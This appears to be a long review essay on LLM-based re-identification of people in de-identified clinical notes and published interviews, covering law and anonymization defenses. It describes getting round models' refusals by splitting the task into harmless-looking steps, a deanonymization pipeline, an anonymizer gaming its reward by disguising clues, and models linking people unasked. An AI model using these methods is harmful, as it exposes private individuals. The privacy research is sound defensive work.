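Doctors' notes contain much more than the listed identifiers. In *Paradox of De-identification*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) removed those identifiers from 222,949 notes on 170,283 patients of NYU Langone, a large New York hospital system, with a widely used tool called Philter. They then trained a language model to predict six facts from the remaining text: the patient's sex, borough and type of insurance, whether the patient's area was richer or poorer than the median, and the year and month of the note.

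Their model, BERT, dates from 2018 and is about one sixtieth the size of the smaller Llama 2. It recovered sex with more than 99.7% accuracy. For borough, Jiang and colleagues report AUC scores, on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect:

| What the model read | AUC for borough |
|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 58.57 |
| De-identified note | 78.35 |
| Original note with identifiers | 82.78 |

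Illness varies by neighborhood, so even a bare diagnosis gives some information about where a patient lives, and the rest of the note adds much more. In an example invented by Jiang and colleagues, a patient is pregnant and loves dressage, so a reader can infer that the patient is an adult woman who probably lives in a wealthy area. The researchers conclude that most of the risk comes from content that hospitals consider safe to share. They call this a paradox because the medical content is also the reason for sharing the notes.

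Some of these results are less alarming than they look. Safe Harbor doesn't require hospitals to hide a patient's sex, so a de-identified note can still say "she". It also lets them publish the first three digits of most ZIP codes, which in New York usually identify the borough. The comparison with the original notes is also weak evidence. A good model should do very well on notes that still contain addresses, so a score of 82.78 suggests either that few notes mention one or that BERT was bad at using them. Some of the 78.35 may also come from identifiers that Philter missed. Missed identifiers can't explain the result for diagnosis alone, which is small but shows a leak that a better filter wouldn't fix.

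Jiang and colleagues then used the predictions to look for individual patients. Their attacker searches a patient database for everyone who matches the predicted facts and picks one person at random. If $P_G$ is the probability that the matching group $\Omega$ includes the right patient, the attack succeeds with probability

$$P_{\text{reid}} = P_G \times \frac{1}{|\Omega|}$$

An attacker who also accepts the model's second and third guesses gets a larger group of possible matches, which is more likely to include the patient. At the best setting, the attack identified the right patient 0.34% of the time, or about once in 300 attempts. Always guessing the most common values succeeded at most 0.0091% of the time.

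The attacker needs a complete list of patients and, to train the model, notes from patients whose six facts are already known. A thousand such notes were enough to beat chance on all six facts, but an outsider would still have to obtain them. Jiang and colleagues also apply the 0.34% to all 278 million Americans in cities and estimate that more than 800,000 people are exposed. This projection is unsound because more people match the same six facts in a larger population, so a random pick is less likely to be right. But no real attacker would pick at random. Jiang and colleagues expect a model that can search the web to do considerably better, and a rider who competes in dressage, for example, is probably easy to find online.

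The model used on the notes in this case was no more capable than one the hospital could have used itself. BERT was eight years old and free, and any hospital that shares notes could have trained it on its own records before releasing the notes. The Census Bureau could likewise have attacked its own 2010 tables before publishing them.

### Thirteen detectors and 400 German letters

In September 2026, a German-led team reported much better results for *pseudonymization*, which replaces each identifier with a stand-in, such as a different name (Maier, Hinrichs-Mayer and colleagues, *The Text Beside the Image*, 2026). In a newsletter post of the same title, dated 12 October 2026, Maier concludes that with enough detectors "pseudonymising clinical free text has become very safe".

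The team ran 13 detectors over each text, including several language models, and replaced everything that any of them flagged. Each extra detector helps less than it would if misses were independent, because detectors tend to miss the same names. With independent misses, two detectors that each missed 10% of names would together miss only 1%. On Arabic texts, all 13 together still missed about 12% of the words in people's names.

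In 400 German discharge letters, the method left only one of 2,800 mentions of people readable. But the detectors also flagged about 13% of the words that weren't identifiers, and 38% of such words in a large collection of emails from the energy company Enron. Maier and colleagues altered fewer of these words when they required at least two detectors to agree, but the number of names left readable in the emails rose from 152 to 1,816.

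Maier and colleagues also tried to link texts about the same person by comparing the words around each name. In the original emails, this method ranked the right person first 72% of the time. After pseudonymization, it did so 0.9% of the time, or 3.9% if the attacker could train on examples. Chance was 0.03%. On the pseudonymized German letters, the trained attack did no better than chance. But it succeeded only 2.7% of the time even on the unprotected letters, partly because more than half of the patients appear in a single letter. They therefore say that the near-zero result is due more to the letters than to the protection.

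Another test by Maier and colleagues shows how easily whoever hides personal details can misjudge what a reader will infer. They gave a language model passages from court judgments, each with one person's name replaced, and asked it to choose the right name from ten. The model was right 34% of the time when the replacement was a neutral marker for a person, but only 11% of the time, about the level of chance, when it was another realistic name. They think the model remembered some of these public judgments from its training and that the false name misled it.

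Anyone can replace the false names with neutral markers and get a text identical to the version with markers. The text with false names therefore leaks at least as much as that version. A guardian who had tested only the false names would have concluded that the text was safe, even though a reader could triple its score with a simple search and replace.

### How both results can hold

Maier and colleagues measured whether names remained after de-identification and whether a reader could link a text to a person, while Jiang and colleagues mainly measured whether a reader could infer traits. A letter can pass the first test and fail the second, because a mention of a hysterectomy still indicates the patient's sex after her name is deleted. Neither team ran the other's test. Maier's team didn't ask a model to infer anyone's sex or neighborhood, and they left all the dates in the letters, though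 they warn that dates can help to re-identify patients.

The two studies roughly agree that attempts to name patients rarely succeed. Their conclusions sound different because Jiang and colleagues ask how many patients a rate of 0.34% would expose in a large collection, while Maier compares protected texts with unprotected ones. Maier's advice to spend money on finding more identifiers rather than on cleverer replacements is sound for protecting names, but it does not protect the traits that Jiang and colleagues recovered.

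Counting missed identifiers requires knowing where all the identifiers are, which raises a problem similar to the one with the Reddit labels. *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI That De-identification Systems and Their Gold Standards* (2026) reports that a language model with instructions tailored to one institution found identifiers that both the de-identification software and the reference answers had missed. Software can score 100% against such answers and still leave names in the text. Maier and colleagues avoided this by inserting artificial identifiers at known locations in letters that had already been de-identified, but their count doesn't include any real identifiers that the earlier de-identification missed.

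### The reader that the law expects

No guardian can test every reader, so the law has to settle which readers a guardian must plan for. The test in European law is whether anyone could identify the person by "means reasonably likely to be used". Under the General Data Protection Regulation, guardians should consider the cost and time involved, the technology available when they process the data, and technological developments.

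The EU's Court of Justice ruled on whose means of identifying people count in *EDPS v SRB* on 4 September 2025. The Single Resolution Board, the EU agency that deals with failing banks, had collected comments from shareholders and creditors of the Spanish bank Banco Popular. It replaced the names on some of the comments with codes and sent them to the consulting firm Deloitte, but kept the key to the codes. The European Data Protection Supervisor, the watchdog for EU institutions, objected that the Board hadn't told the commenters that it would share their comments with Deloitte.

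The court held that coded comments can be personal data for the Board but not for Deloitte, provided Deloitte has no reasonable means of identifying who wrote them. The Board still had to tell the commenters about Deloitte, because that duty depends on whether the Board could identify them when it collected the comments.

Under the ruling, a text's status depends on who is reading it, much as V-information does. The status can therefore change while the text stays the same. If a language model could work out from a comment's content who wrote it, a firm that uses such a model may have means of identification that it lacked when the comment arrived.

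In November 2025 the European Commission proposed adding a version of this to the regulation. Under its draft, information wouldn't become personal data for one organization merely because a later recipient could identify the person. In February 2026 the EU's data protection authorities urged lawmakers not to adopt the new definition. For a guardian with a weak model, the draft would largely remove the duty to consider later readers with stronger models, who pose most of the danger.

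The UK's regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, describes the reader as a person, a *motivated intruder* who starts without prior knowledge but wants to identify someone in the data. The intruder is reasonably competent, uses the internet, libraries and public records, and may question people who know more. The guardian doesn't have to assume that the intruder has specialist skills, such as hacking, or will commit a crime.

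The motivated intruder test is practical because a guardian can hire someone to play the intruder. But it relies on distinguishing ordinary competence from specialist skill, and language models have expanded what people without specialist skill can do. Profiling 520 people from their comments took two researchers more than a hundred hours. Anyone with a chatbot can now do it, so a motivated intruder in 2026 is far more capable than one in 2020, even though the same description fits both.

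### A reader that improves every few months

Unlike Safe Harbor's fixed list, the European and British tests can adapt as models get better at identifying people. Bloomberg Law's *AI Identification Means Anonymization Isn't a Safe Legal Harbor* (2026) warns companies that AI is undermining the assumption that data without direct identifiers carries little legal risk. Under a test that considers available technology, a company's legal position gets worse as models improve, even if the company changes nothing.

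However, these tests mainly concern identification. A reader who infers a patient's borough, income and insurance without learning who the patient is may not have identified anybody. The tests therefore largely don't cover the Reddit and NYU results on traits, unless the traits are precise enough to lead to a name.

Under these tests, the guardian also has to decide how far ahead to look. In 2007 the EU's data protection authorities advised organizations that keep data for ten years to consider what might identify people in the ninth year. Someone who followed this advice with a ten-year dataset from 2016 would have had to predict what the models of 2025 could infer.

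Some American experts deal with this by putting an expiry date on their certificates, after which the hospital must have the risk reassessed. This helps if the hospital controls access to the notes, because it can stop sharing them when a stronger model appears. Once a text is public, a new assessment can only show that it's no longer safe.

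## Published interviews, redacted once and read by models of different strength

On 4 December 2025 Anthropic published the transcripts of 1,250 interviews, each 10 to 15 minutes long, in which its language model Claude asked a working adult about their use of AI. Anthropic (2025) recruited 1,000 people from the general workforce, 125 from creative professions and 125 from science, and reports that all of them agreed to the public release. The company removed names, publication titles and some other details before publishing the transcripts, but it has had no control over copies since. Several research teams have tried to identify the participants from the same redacted text.

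### Finding the scientists

The scientists were easy to identify because Claude asked each of them to describe a recent research project from the first idea to the final output. Deleting a paper's title doesn't hide much if the author explains the paper's contents in the interview.

Northeastern University's *Anthropic’s ‘anonymous’ interviews cracked by professor with an LLM* (2026) reports that Tianshi Li, a computer scientist there, had her first matches within a day. In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, Li (2026) explains that a language model first picked out the 24 scientists' transcripts that seemed to discuss published work. A *search agent*, a language model that issues its own web searches while working on a task, then looked for publications that fitted each description and rated its confidence in them. Each attempt took about four minutes and cost less than 50 cents.

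Seven transcripts had a match with the highest rating, and Li accepted six of them after checking by hand. Some of the matching works were dissertations, which have a single author and so identify the interviewee. A paper with several authors only narrows the search to a small group.

In the seventh case, the project was apparently still under review, and the agent had found earlier papers by many of the same people. Li expects that this scientist will be identifiable once the paper comes out. Even a guardian who tested that transcript with the best model available on the day of the release would have found no matching paper, because it hadn't been published yet.

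Commercial models often refuse to identify anonymous people. Li got around this by splitting the work into tasks that look harmless, such as finding a paper from a description of it. Li also found that several participants revealed the details that identified them only when answering Claude's follow-up questions.

Li reported the matches to Anthropic on 5 December and suggested withdrawing the dataset and asking the participants for consent again. Anthropic replied that the participants had agreed to the release of their raw transcripts, and that it had advised them not to share identifying information if they wanted to stay anonymous. It called the redaction "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". But the script for the general workforce included the line "anything you share won't be personally attributed to you", which many people would take as a promise of anonymity. Li points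 out that some participants doubted their own technical skills or implied criticism of their colleagues.

For a later study of 81,000 people, Anthropic removed identifying details from the answers before its researchers analyzed them. It also manually reviewed the quotes it published.

### Matching accounts at scale

In February 2026 a second team ran a search agent on 33 of the 125 scientists. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) report in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* that the agent named 11 of them. The team judged nine of the names correct and rejected two because the transcript contradicted the person's academic record. Their success rate was 27%, close to the 25% Li achieved with six names from fewer transcripts. Neither team had a list of the real names to check against.

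To get reliable figures, Lermen and colleagues used online accounts with known owners. They collected 987 LinkedIn profiles that people had linked to from their accounts on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers. They then deleted names, links and other direct identifiers from the Hacker News accounts and tried to match each LinkedIn profile to the right account among about 89,000.

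Their method has four steps:

1. *Extract.* A language model condenses everything an account has posted into a short profile of the person's work, location and interests.
2. *Search.* Another model converts each profile into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that similar profiles get similar numbers. A program retrieves the 100 closest candidates.
3. *Reason.* A cheap model picks the likeliest candidate or none, and a more capable one compares the chosen pair in detail.
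4. *Calibrate.* The model gives each match a confidence score, and the attacker throws away the matches below some threshold.

A higher threshold improves *precision*, the share of the attacker's matches that are right, but lowers *recall*, the share of all targets that the attacker matches correctly. At 90% precision, recall was 68% with 1,000 candidate accounts and 55% with all 89,000. In another test, the researchers split people's Reddit histories into two parts at least a year apart and tried to match the parts. At the same precision, recall was 67%, compared with 0.4% for an adaptation of the Netflix attack. These figures are for matching accounts to each other, and there is no comparable figure for the interviews.

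In the LinkedIn test, a stronger attacker also found more matches in the same material. At 99% precision, the embedding search alone had a recall of 4.4%. Adding the reasoning step raised recall to 36.0% when GPT-5.2 reasoned briefly and to 45.1% when it reasoned at length. The longer reasoning made no difference at 90% precision, so it mainly increased the number of matches that the attacker could be almost certain of.

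Every target in these tests had a match among the candidates, whereas many real targets have no public profile to find. Let $\pi$ be the share of targets who do have a match. Among them, the attacker names the right person at rate $r$ and a wrong one at rate $w$. Among targets with no match, the attacker wrongly names someone at rate $f$. Then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi r}{\pi r + \pi w + (1-\pi) f}$$

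Suppose $r$ is 50%, $w$ is zero and $f$ is 1%. If every target has a match, every name the attacker gives is right. If only one target in a hundred has a match, precision falls to 34%, because most of the names are for the 99 targets without one.

Lermen and colleagues estimate that their method could still find 9% of the matchable people at 90% precision if only one target in 10,000 had a match. By the formula, $f$ would then have to be about one in a million. They tested 5,000 people without a match, which is far too few to establish such a low rate. The results for pools where most people have a match are better supported.

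### Names that nobody asked for

A model may also identify someone when its user has no interest in who they are. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) tested this with pairs of small invented tables. One table in each pair identifies its ten people and the other is anonymous. The two tables share five columns and exactly one person. In one example, the first table covers customers' purchases, the second contains anonymous product reviews, and the user asks whether active reviewers spend more in the long run.

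The researchers ran 60 such pairs with three different requests. This is how often the models linked the shared person's two records:

| Request | o4-mini | GPT-5 | Claude 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary analysis | 40% | 13% | 77% |
| Find anyone who is in both tables | 48% | 85% | 92% |
| Find a particular customer in the anonymous table | 72% | 85% | 98% |

It is less surprising that Claude often linked people during ordinary analyses given that Ko and colleagues designed the tasks to need both tables, and matching rows is a natural way to combine them. But the linking wasn't necessary, since GPT-5 completed 87% of the same tasks and seldom linked anyone.

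GPT-5 could find the person but usually did so only when asked. A guardian who tested a release by giving GPT-5 routine work would easily conclude, wrongly, that the model couldn't find the person.

Instructions to protect privacy reduced Claude's rate on ordinary analyses from 77% to 7%, and the share of tasks it completed fell by five percentage points. The instructions only help if whoever runs the model includes them.

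Ko and colleagues also gave the scientists' interviews to a search agent and found public evidence for six identifications. They can't tell whether these are the same six people Li identified, because neither team has published the names. In one case, the agent matched the interviewee's research philosophy to nearly identical wording on a public profile. An editor looking for project details could easily have left that passage in.

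### Interviews with known answers

Wen and Li (2026), in *AGENTDOXX*, extended the search to all 1,250 interviews. In the first pass, GPT-5.4 Mini reported a confident result for 124 of them, but in 60 cases it had only found Anthropic's own dataset online. Wen and Li repeated the search up to four times for each transcript that led to a named person, and kept the match if the same name came up at least three times. That left 43 matches, or 3.4% of the interviews, while the benchmark in *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (2026) has 53.

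Repeating a search filters out lucky guesses, but a misleading clue may well lead the model to the same wrong person again. No participant has publicly confirmed any of the 43. Without the real identities, it is also impossible to count the people the agent missed.

Wen and Li therefore created 822 artificial interviews about real people whose identities they knew. These people had answered questions from the public on the Reddit forum r/IAmA, where they gave their names and linked to pages about themselves. A language model extracted facts from those pages. GPT-5.4 Mini then wrote an interview with each person about using AI at work, following eight questions based on Anthropic's. Wen and Li removed people's names and details such as the name of a company the speaker had founded.

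Human judges who saw a mixture of the artificial interviews and real Anthropic interviews told them apart 49% of the time, no better than chance. However, the judges assessed whether the speaker sounded human, not how much the speaker revealed. GPT-5.4 Mini was told to include as many of the supplied facts as it naturally could, and every one of those facts came from a public web page. Real interviewees also talk about things that no web page mentions, so the artificial interviews are probably easier to trace than real ones. Wen and Li warn against reading their results as the risk to the general population, since all their subjects had chosen to share information about themselves online.

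They tested 15 combinations of model, reasoning effort and access to web search. The 11 with search used the same search service, could make up to ten searches per interview, and got no results from r/IAmA. The best five each identified between 47.0% and 48.3% of the 822 people.

Without web search, three models with downloadable weights (Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4 Flash) still identified between 15% and 28% of the people from what they had learned in training. GPT-4.1 Mini identified only 2.8%.

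Search records show that in 184 interviews, Kimi K3 searched for the right name before any result had shown it. When Wen and Li reran those interviews without search, it still got 81% right, so it had mostly been checking a guess from memory. In another 19% of all interviews, it searched for the right name only after a result had shown it, and without search it got only a quarter of these right.

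Finding the right page was the hardest step. When the person's name appeared in a search result, the models identified that person 91% of the time, but even the best configuration's searches returned the name for only 53% of interviews. A better search engine would therefore probably raise the success rate even if the language models stayed the same. A guardian who tracks only new models could miss that added risk.

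The models' confidence ratings were also a good guide to which answers were right. For the six strongest configurations by this measure, between 18% and 45% of all suggested names were right, compared with between 89% and 97% of the names rated high-confidence. An attacker can use these ratings to discard most of the wrong guesses without knowing any of the answers.

Fame was a poor predictor of who was at risk of being identified. On average, the configurations confidently and correctly named 51% of the professors but only 6% of the actors. Wen and Li suggest that a professor's employer, research field and publications together point to one person, whereas many actors are credited in the same film.

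### The same edit for different readers

Wen and Li then masked names, places and similar details in 143 of the interviews with Presidio, a free Microsoft tool. This changed 0.42% of the characters. Because every reader got the same masked text, any difference in the results comes from the readers. The table shows the percentage of the 143 people whom some of the configurations identified, and includes two other defenses:

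| Reader | Unedited | Names masked | False details | Risky passages deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Mini, no search | 11.2 | 5.6 | 5.6 | 3.5 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 42.0 | 26.6 | 15.4 | 11.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 42.7 | 35.0 | 14.7 | 10.5 |
| GPT-5 Mini, high effort | 84.6 | 68.5 | 39.9 | 35.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, highest effort | 95.1 | 79.0 | 46.2 | 50.3 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 97.2 | 79.0 | 51.7 | 53.8 |
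| Kimi K3 | 97.2 | 85.3 | 56.6 | 54.5 |
| Mean of all 12 tested | 75.1 | 62.0 | 34.2 | 35.1 |

With search, GPT-4.1 Mini identified 60 people before masking and 38 after, a drop of more than a third. Kimi K3 identified 139 before and 122 after, a drop of about an eighth. A guardian who checked the masked interviews with GPT-4.1 Mini would have expected about one person in four to be identifiable, but Kimi K3 could identify more than four in five.

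The contrast is less regular than this pair suggests. Llama 4 Maverick did about as well as GPT-4.1 Mini on the unedited interviews but lost only 18% of its successes after masking. GLM-5.3 Flash matched Kimi K3 on the unedited interviews and lost 19%. Apart from GPT-4.1 Mini, every model lost between 7% and about 20%. A guardian using Llama would therefore have measured the relative effect of masking fairly well but badly underestimated how many people a stronger model could name. The guardian could not have known from the results for GPT-4.1 Mini and Llama which of the two to trust.

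Wen and Li chose the 143 interviews in a way that raises all the percentages. They grouped the interviews by how many of the 12 configurations had identified the person and drew a random sample from each group. They left out anyone whom none of the 12 had identified, since a defense can't be shown to protect someone who couldn't be identified without it. Kimi K3 identified at most 48.3% of all 822 people, but 97.2% of the sample.

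Leaving out the unidentified people explains only part of that jump. At least one configuration had succeeded on 506 interviews or more, so Kimi K3's rate among those was at most about 78%. The sample must also overrepresent easy cases. It is suitable for comparing readers and defenses, but not for estimating how many people in an ordinary collection would remain identifiable after masking.

Some of the losses may also be due to chance rather than masking. Wen and Li note that an agent's searches vary from run to run, and they chose interviews on which attacks had already succeeded. A few of those attacks would probably have failed on a second try, even with the text unchanged. Wen and Li don't report rerunning the attacks on the unchanged text, which would have shown how much of the drop was chance.

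### False details and a model trained on search records

Masking names leaves descriptions of jobs and projects in place. Paraphrasing the masked interviews lowered the mean success rate from 62.0% to 45.9%.

Wen and Li also tried replacing true details with plausible false ones. They gave a language model the list of facts about each person and had it change every one it found in the interview. This reduced the mean success rate from 75.1% to 34.2%, and for 44 of the 143 people no configuration succeeded. But several of the models that reason at length detected that the false details contradicted the rest of the interview, treated them as transcription errors, and kept the right name.

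False details also make the interview less useful to honest readers, who can't tell which statements the guardian invented. They may also lead an attacker to an unrelated person, which Wen and Li warn only moves the harm.

Wen and Li also trained a small guardian on the behavior of stronger readers. For each interview, GPT-5.4 Mini received the list of facts about the person, the attackers' search queries and results, and the written reasoning of three of the models. It marked the passages that had helped to identify the person. Wen and Li used these markings to train the guardian, Qwen-2.5-7B (7 billion parameters), to find such passages from the interview alone.

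Before training, 20% of the text that Qwen marked as risky overlapped with GPT-5.4 Mini's markings. Afterwards, 77% did, and Qwen marked about a third as much text as before. It still missed nearly half of what GPT-5.4 Mini had marked.

Deleting the passages that Qwen chose reduced the mean success rate to 35.1%, compared with 62.0% for masking names. But it changed 2.64% of the characters, about six times as much as masking did. Wen and Li don't report the effect of deleting the same amount of text elsewhere, so it is hard to separate the benefit of choosing better passages from that of deleting more. When they paraphrased Qwen's passages instead of deleting them, the mean success rate was 48.4%, slightly worse than masking and paraphrasing, though it changed less text.

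Still, a small model can learn from examples which kinds of phrases stronger models search for, even if it can't infer why they are revealing. But the guardian needs access to those stronger models before the release. This test also used the same attackers that had supplied the training examples, and Wen and Li say the method still needs testing on new attackers and other groups of people.

The stronger models also still identified more people after the deletions. Kimi K3 identified 54.5%, nearly five times the 11.2% that GPT-4.1 Mini identified with search. Before any editing, the ratio was a little over two to one. The defense worked well against both models, but testing it only on GPT-4.1 Mini would have misled a guardian even more than after masking.

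Leaving the text unchanged and telling the model reading it not to identify anyone produced the lowest mean success rate, 21.6%. The rate for GPT-5.6 Terra at its highest effort fell from 95.1% to zero, while Llama 4 Maverick did not follow the instruction and its rate rose slightly. In 37% of the responses that withheld a name, the correct name had already appeared in the model's search results. An attacker can leave the instruction out, so the guardian can't rely on it once the text is public.

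### Asking the people themselves

Some of the same researchers later had volunteers check what an AI agent found out about them. The agent, described in *AI Agents Enable Mass Profiling* (Paleka, Lermen and colleagues, December 2026), compiles a dossier on a given person from sources that anyone can query online. On intrusive questions about the volunteers' families, relationships and locations, agents did as well as professional investigators at one eighteenth of the cost. Volunteers rated their dossiers as highly accurate and estimated that compiling each one would have taken a person 30 hours (median).

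This agent knows from the start whom it is investigating, so the study doesn't confirm any of the interview matches. It does show what else a reader could learn once a redacted interview has led to a name. In one dossier, the agent worked out the volunteer's home address from the family's email domain, which was an abbreviation of the street name followed by the house number. The volunteer didn't think the address was recorded anywhere on the internet, and wrote that the agent "must have puzzled it out by itself".

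## Small anonymizers tested against larger readers

Before releasing a text, a guardian can try to infer the hidden facts from it and keep editing until it no longer can. But if it uses a small model for this check, it may miss what a larger reader would find. Several research teams have built small anonymizers that edit this way and then had a much larger model read the results. These experiments are the most direct tests of whether a weaker guardian can hide facts from a stronger reader.

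### Guess, edit, guess again

Staab and colleagues call the method *adversarial anonymization*. The guardian chooses which attributes to hide, such as age, sex and location. Two models, or one model in two roles, then take turns:

1. An inference model reads the current text, guesses each attribute and explains which clues it used.
2. An editing model gets the guesses and explanations, and rewrites the passages that gave the attributes away.
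3. The inference model tries again on the new version, without seeing the earlier ones.
4. The loop ends when the inference model can no longer infer any of the attributes, or after a fixed number of rounds.

In one example, the first edit removed direct references to the writer's sex. The inference model still guessed the writer's sex from subtler wording, but could no longer tell after a second edit.

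The main test used 426 Reddit profiles of up to about 700 words each. GPT-4 inferred 86.7% of the labeled attributes from the original comments and 66.3% from comments masked by Microsoft's commercial tool. It inferred 41.6% after five rounds of adversarial anonymization, in which GPT-4 both guessed the attributes and edited the comments. GPT-4 hid less in five rounds of editing without the guesses than in two rounds with them.

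The edited texts were also more pleasant to read. In a study with 50 participants, most raters considered 93% of GPT-4's versions usable in an online conversation, compared with 37% of the commercial tool's.

Some of the remaining 41.6% is less serious than it sounds. After three rounds, GPT-4 named the right city only 1.3% of the time, but the right country 46.1% of the time. A reader who guesses the United States for every Reddit user will often be right without any clue from the text.

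Staab and colleagues tested five sizes of Qwen, a model family from Alibaba, as anonymizers, from 4 billion parameters (4B) to 72B. Each size balanced privacy and utility better than the smaller ones. They conclude that better anonymizers can offset the threat from more capable attackers. This is encouraging for a guardian whose model is as capable as the reader's. But they later concede that the method is "naturally bounded by the strength of the feedback adversary", which is more relevant to guardians with weaker models.

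An appendix compares how much five models could infer from the same texts after GPT-4 had edited them. GPT-3.5 and the 8B version of Llama 3.1 inferred clearly less than the others, so a guardian who had checked the texts with either would have overestimated their safety. GPT-4, the 70B Llama 3.1 and Claude 3 Opus agreed closely for four rounds. In the fifth, GPT-4 overestimated the protection by about 4%. Staab and colleagues suggest that it had concentrated on passages that matched its own biased guesses. The 41.6% figure comes from GPT-4 checking its own edits, so an equally capable reader would probably do slightly better.

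### Training a small model to attack and edit

To use GPT-4 as the guardian, a hospital or company has to send the unedited text to OpenAI, which may itself breach privacy. Running a model on its own computers avoids this, but that model is usually much smaller.

Kim, Jeon and Shin (2025), in *Self-Refining Language Model Anonymizers via Adversarial Distillation*, used *distillation*, which trains a small model on a large model's outputs. GPT-4o ran up to three rounds of adversarial anonymization on comments by 275 fictional people from SynthPAI, the artificial dataset that Wang and colleagues also used. The researchers kept every version of each text, along with GPT-4o's guesses and utility scores, and used these records to train an 8B Llama 3 model to improve texts, guess attributes and score utility. They then trained the model to prefer the better of two rewrites. The resulting system,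 SEAL, runs the whole anonymization loop on its own.

Kim and colleagues tested SEAL on comments by 25 other fictional people, with GPT-4 as the reader. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 62.5% to 39.1% after one round and to 26.3% after three. With GPT-4o as the editor, GPT-4's accuracy was 43.4%, so the small model hid more than its teacher. On 500 harder texts, where the clues run through the whole story, one round of SEAL reduced GPT-4's accuracy from 84.6% to 60.9%, slightly worse than the 56.8% with GPT-4o as the editor. After three rounds, GPT-4 still inferred about half of the attributes.

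One comment in the study reads "Debugging life like it's faulty code!", and the anonymizer has to hide that the writer is a software developer. Microsoft's tool leaves the comment unchanged because it contains no name or place. A paraphrasing program changes "code" to "program", which doesn't hide the job. Some large models write "glitches", which still sounds technical. SEAL turns the sentence into a remark about solving puzzles, which hides the job but loses the joke.

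Larger models also did better among those Kim and colleagues trained, which ranged from about 1B to 8B parameters. The two 8B models did best, while the 3B and 4B models stopped improving after fewer rounds. Even the 1B models beat the commercial tool.

The reader in this test, GPT-4, was no more capable than GPT-4o, which supplied the training data. SEAL therefore shows that a small guardian can learn to hide information from a reader no stronger than the model it learned from. Wen and Li's 7B guardian had the same advantage.

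### A reward for hiding

SEAL can only imitate the edits in its training data. *GRASP* (Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh, August 2026) replaces SEAL's final stage with reinforcement learning, in which a model is scored on its own attempts. It first trains an 8B Llama 3.1 on SEAL's data and freezes a copy. The model then writes eight versions of each text, and the frozen copy attacks and scores each one. Training makes the model more likely to produce versions like those that scored above the group's average.

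Let $\mathcal{P}$ be the set of attributes to hide and $\mathcal{P}'$ those for which the frozen copy makes a confident guess. For a rewritten text $x'$, the privacy reward is

$$r_p(x') = 0.7\left(1 - \frac{|\mathcal{P}'|}{|\mathcal{P}|}\right) + 0.3\left(1 - \frac{1}{|\mathcal{P}'|}\sum_{m \in \mathcal{P}'} \mathrm{conf}(m)\right)$$

where $\mathrm{conf}(m)$ is the copy's confidence in its guess about attribute $m$. If it makes no confident guess, $r_p$ is 1. The copy also gives the text a utility score $r_u$ between 0 and 1, averaged over readability, preserved meaning and the absence of invented content. The total reward is

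$$R(x') = \begin{cases} 0.9\, r_p(x') + 0.1\, r_u(x') & \text{if } r_u(x') \ge 0.55 \text{ and the length is acceptable} \\ -1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The anonymized text must have between half and twice as many words as the original. Without this rule, the model learned to write nearly empty texts, because they leak nothing.

Suppose a comment has four attributes to hide, and the copy still guesses one of them with 80% confidence. The privacy reward is $0.7 \times 0.75 + 0.3 \times 0.2 = 0.585$, and with a utility of 0.8 the total is about 0.61. A vaguer version that lowers the confidence to 60% scores 0.66. A version that removes the clue scores 0.96, even if utility falls to 0.6.

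The confidence term rewards the model for partial progress. When Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh left it out, the eight versions often had the same score, so the model had nothing to learn from, and the finished model hid almost nothing.

The reader in their main test was GLM-5, a far larger model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. On 723 ordinary comments, its accuracy fell from 62.0% to 19.5% after four rounds. On Kim and colleagues' 500 harder texts, it fell from 78.1% to 33.2% after five. Part of the remaining accuracy on the harder texts is luck, since GLM-5 identified sex correctly in every original text labeled for it and in half of them after editing, the rate expected from random guessing. Its accuracy on occupation fell from 62% to 12%.

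An 8B-parameter guardian therefore hid a lot from GLM-5, a much larger reader. But GLM-5 isn't clearly a stronger reader than the older GPT-4. It scored 78.1% on the same 500 texts before any editing, while GPT-4 scored 84.6% in Kim and colleagues' test, though the two teams may have scored the answers differently.

### Disguising a clue or deleting it

The set $\mathcal{P}'$ includes every confident guess, right or wrong, so a text is penalized even if it misleads the attacker. Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh explain that when they penalized only correct guesses, the model learned to keep a clue and reword it just enough for the frozen copy to guess wrong. A stronger reader could still understand the clue.

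Suppose the small model changes the Melbourne driver's complaint about waiting for a hook turn to "waiting to turn right from the left lane", and the frozen copy confidently guesses London. A reward that penalizes only correct guesses would give this version the full privacy score, even though a reader who knows Melbourne's traffic rules would still name the city. The reward that Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh chose penalizes the London guess as much as a guess of Melbourne, so the small model scores higher if it leaves out the turn altogether.

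For a weak guardian, this would be a serious problem, because a test with its own model would report success where a stronger reader succeeds. The evidence for it is thin, however. In the comparison that the paper highlights, GLM-5 inferred 43.0% of the attributes in the harder texts when the reward had penalized only correct guesses, and 37.7% when it had penalized all confident ones. But the first figure comes from the second round of editing and the second from the third. The paper's full results allow a fairer comparison:

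| Round, harder texts | Only correct guesses penalized | All confident guesses penalized |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52.1% | 51.9% |
| 2 | 43.0% | 43.6% |
| 3 | 39.5% | 37.7% |

The gap is less than two points in the third round and is reversed in the second. On ordinary comments, GLM-5 recovered between half a point and two points more when only correct guesses had counted. Differences this small could be noise. For the same fully trained model after one round on ordinary comments, the paper gives GLM-5's accuracy as 31.9% in one table and 37.8% in another. The tables also don't show how often each version fooled the frozen copy, which would distinguish a disguised clue from one the model failed to remove.

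Shao, Pu and colleagues (2025), in *AgentStealth*, had already trained an 8B Llama 3.1 model with a reward that counted only correct guesses. Reinforcement learning raised the share of attributes the model hid from 62.6% to only 63.7%. This fits the explanation about disguise, but it fits the problem of tied scores equally well, because the privacy reward was all or nothing.

Their earlier training on examples helped more, raising the small model's accuracy at guessing attributes from 50% to 65%, about the level of the much larger DeepSeek-V3. Staab and colleagues likewise report that, after special training, an 8B Llama guessed attributes more like the 70B version than like the original 8B model. If the feedback model limits the whole method, a guardian can raise that limit by training the feedback model to guess attributes.

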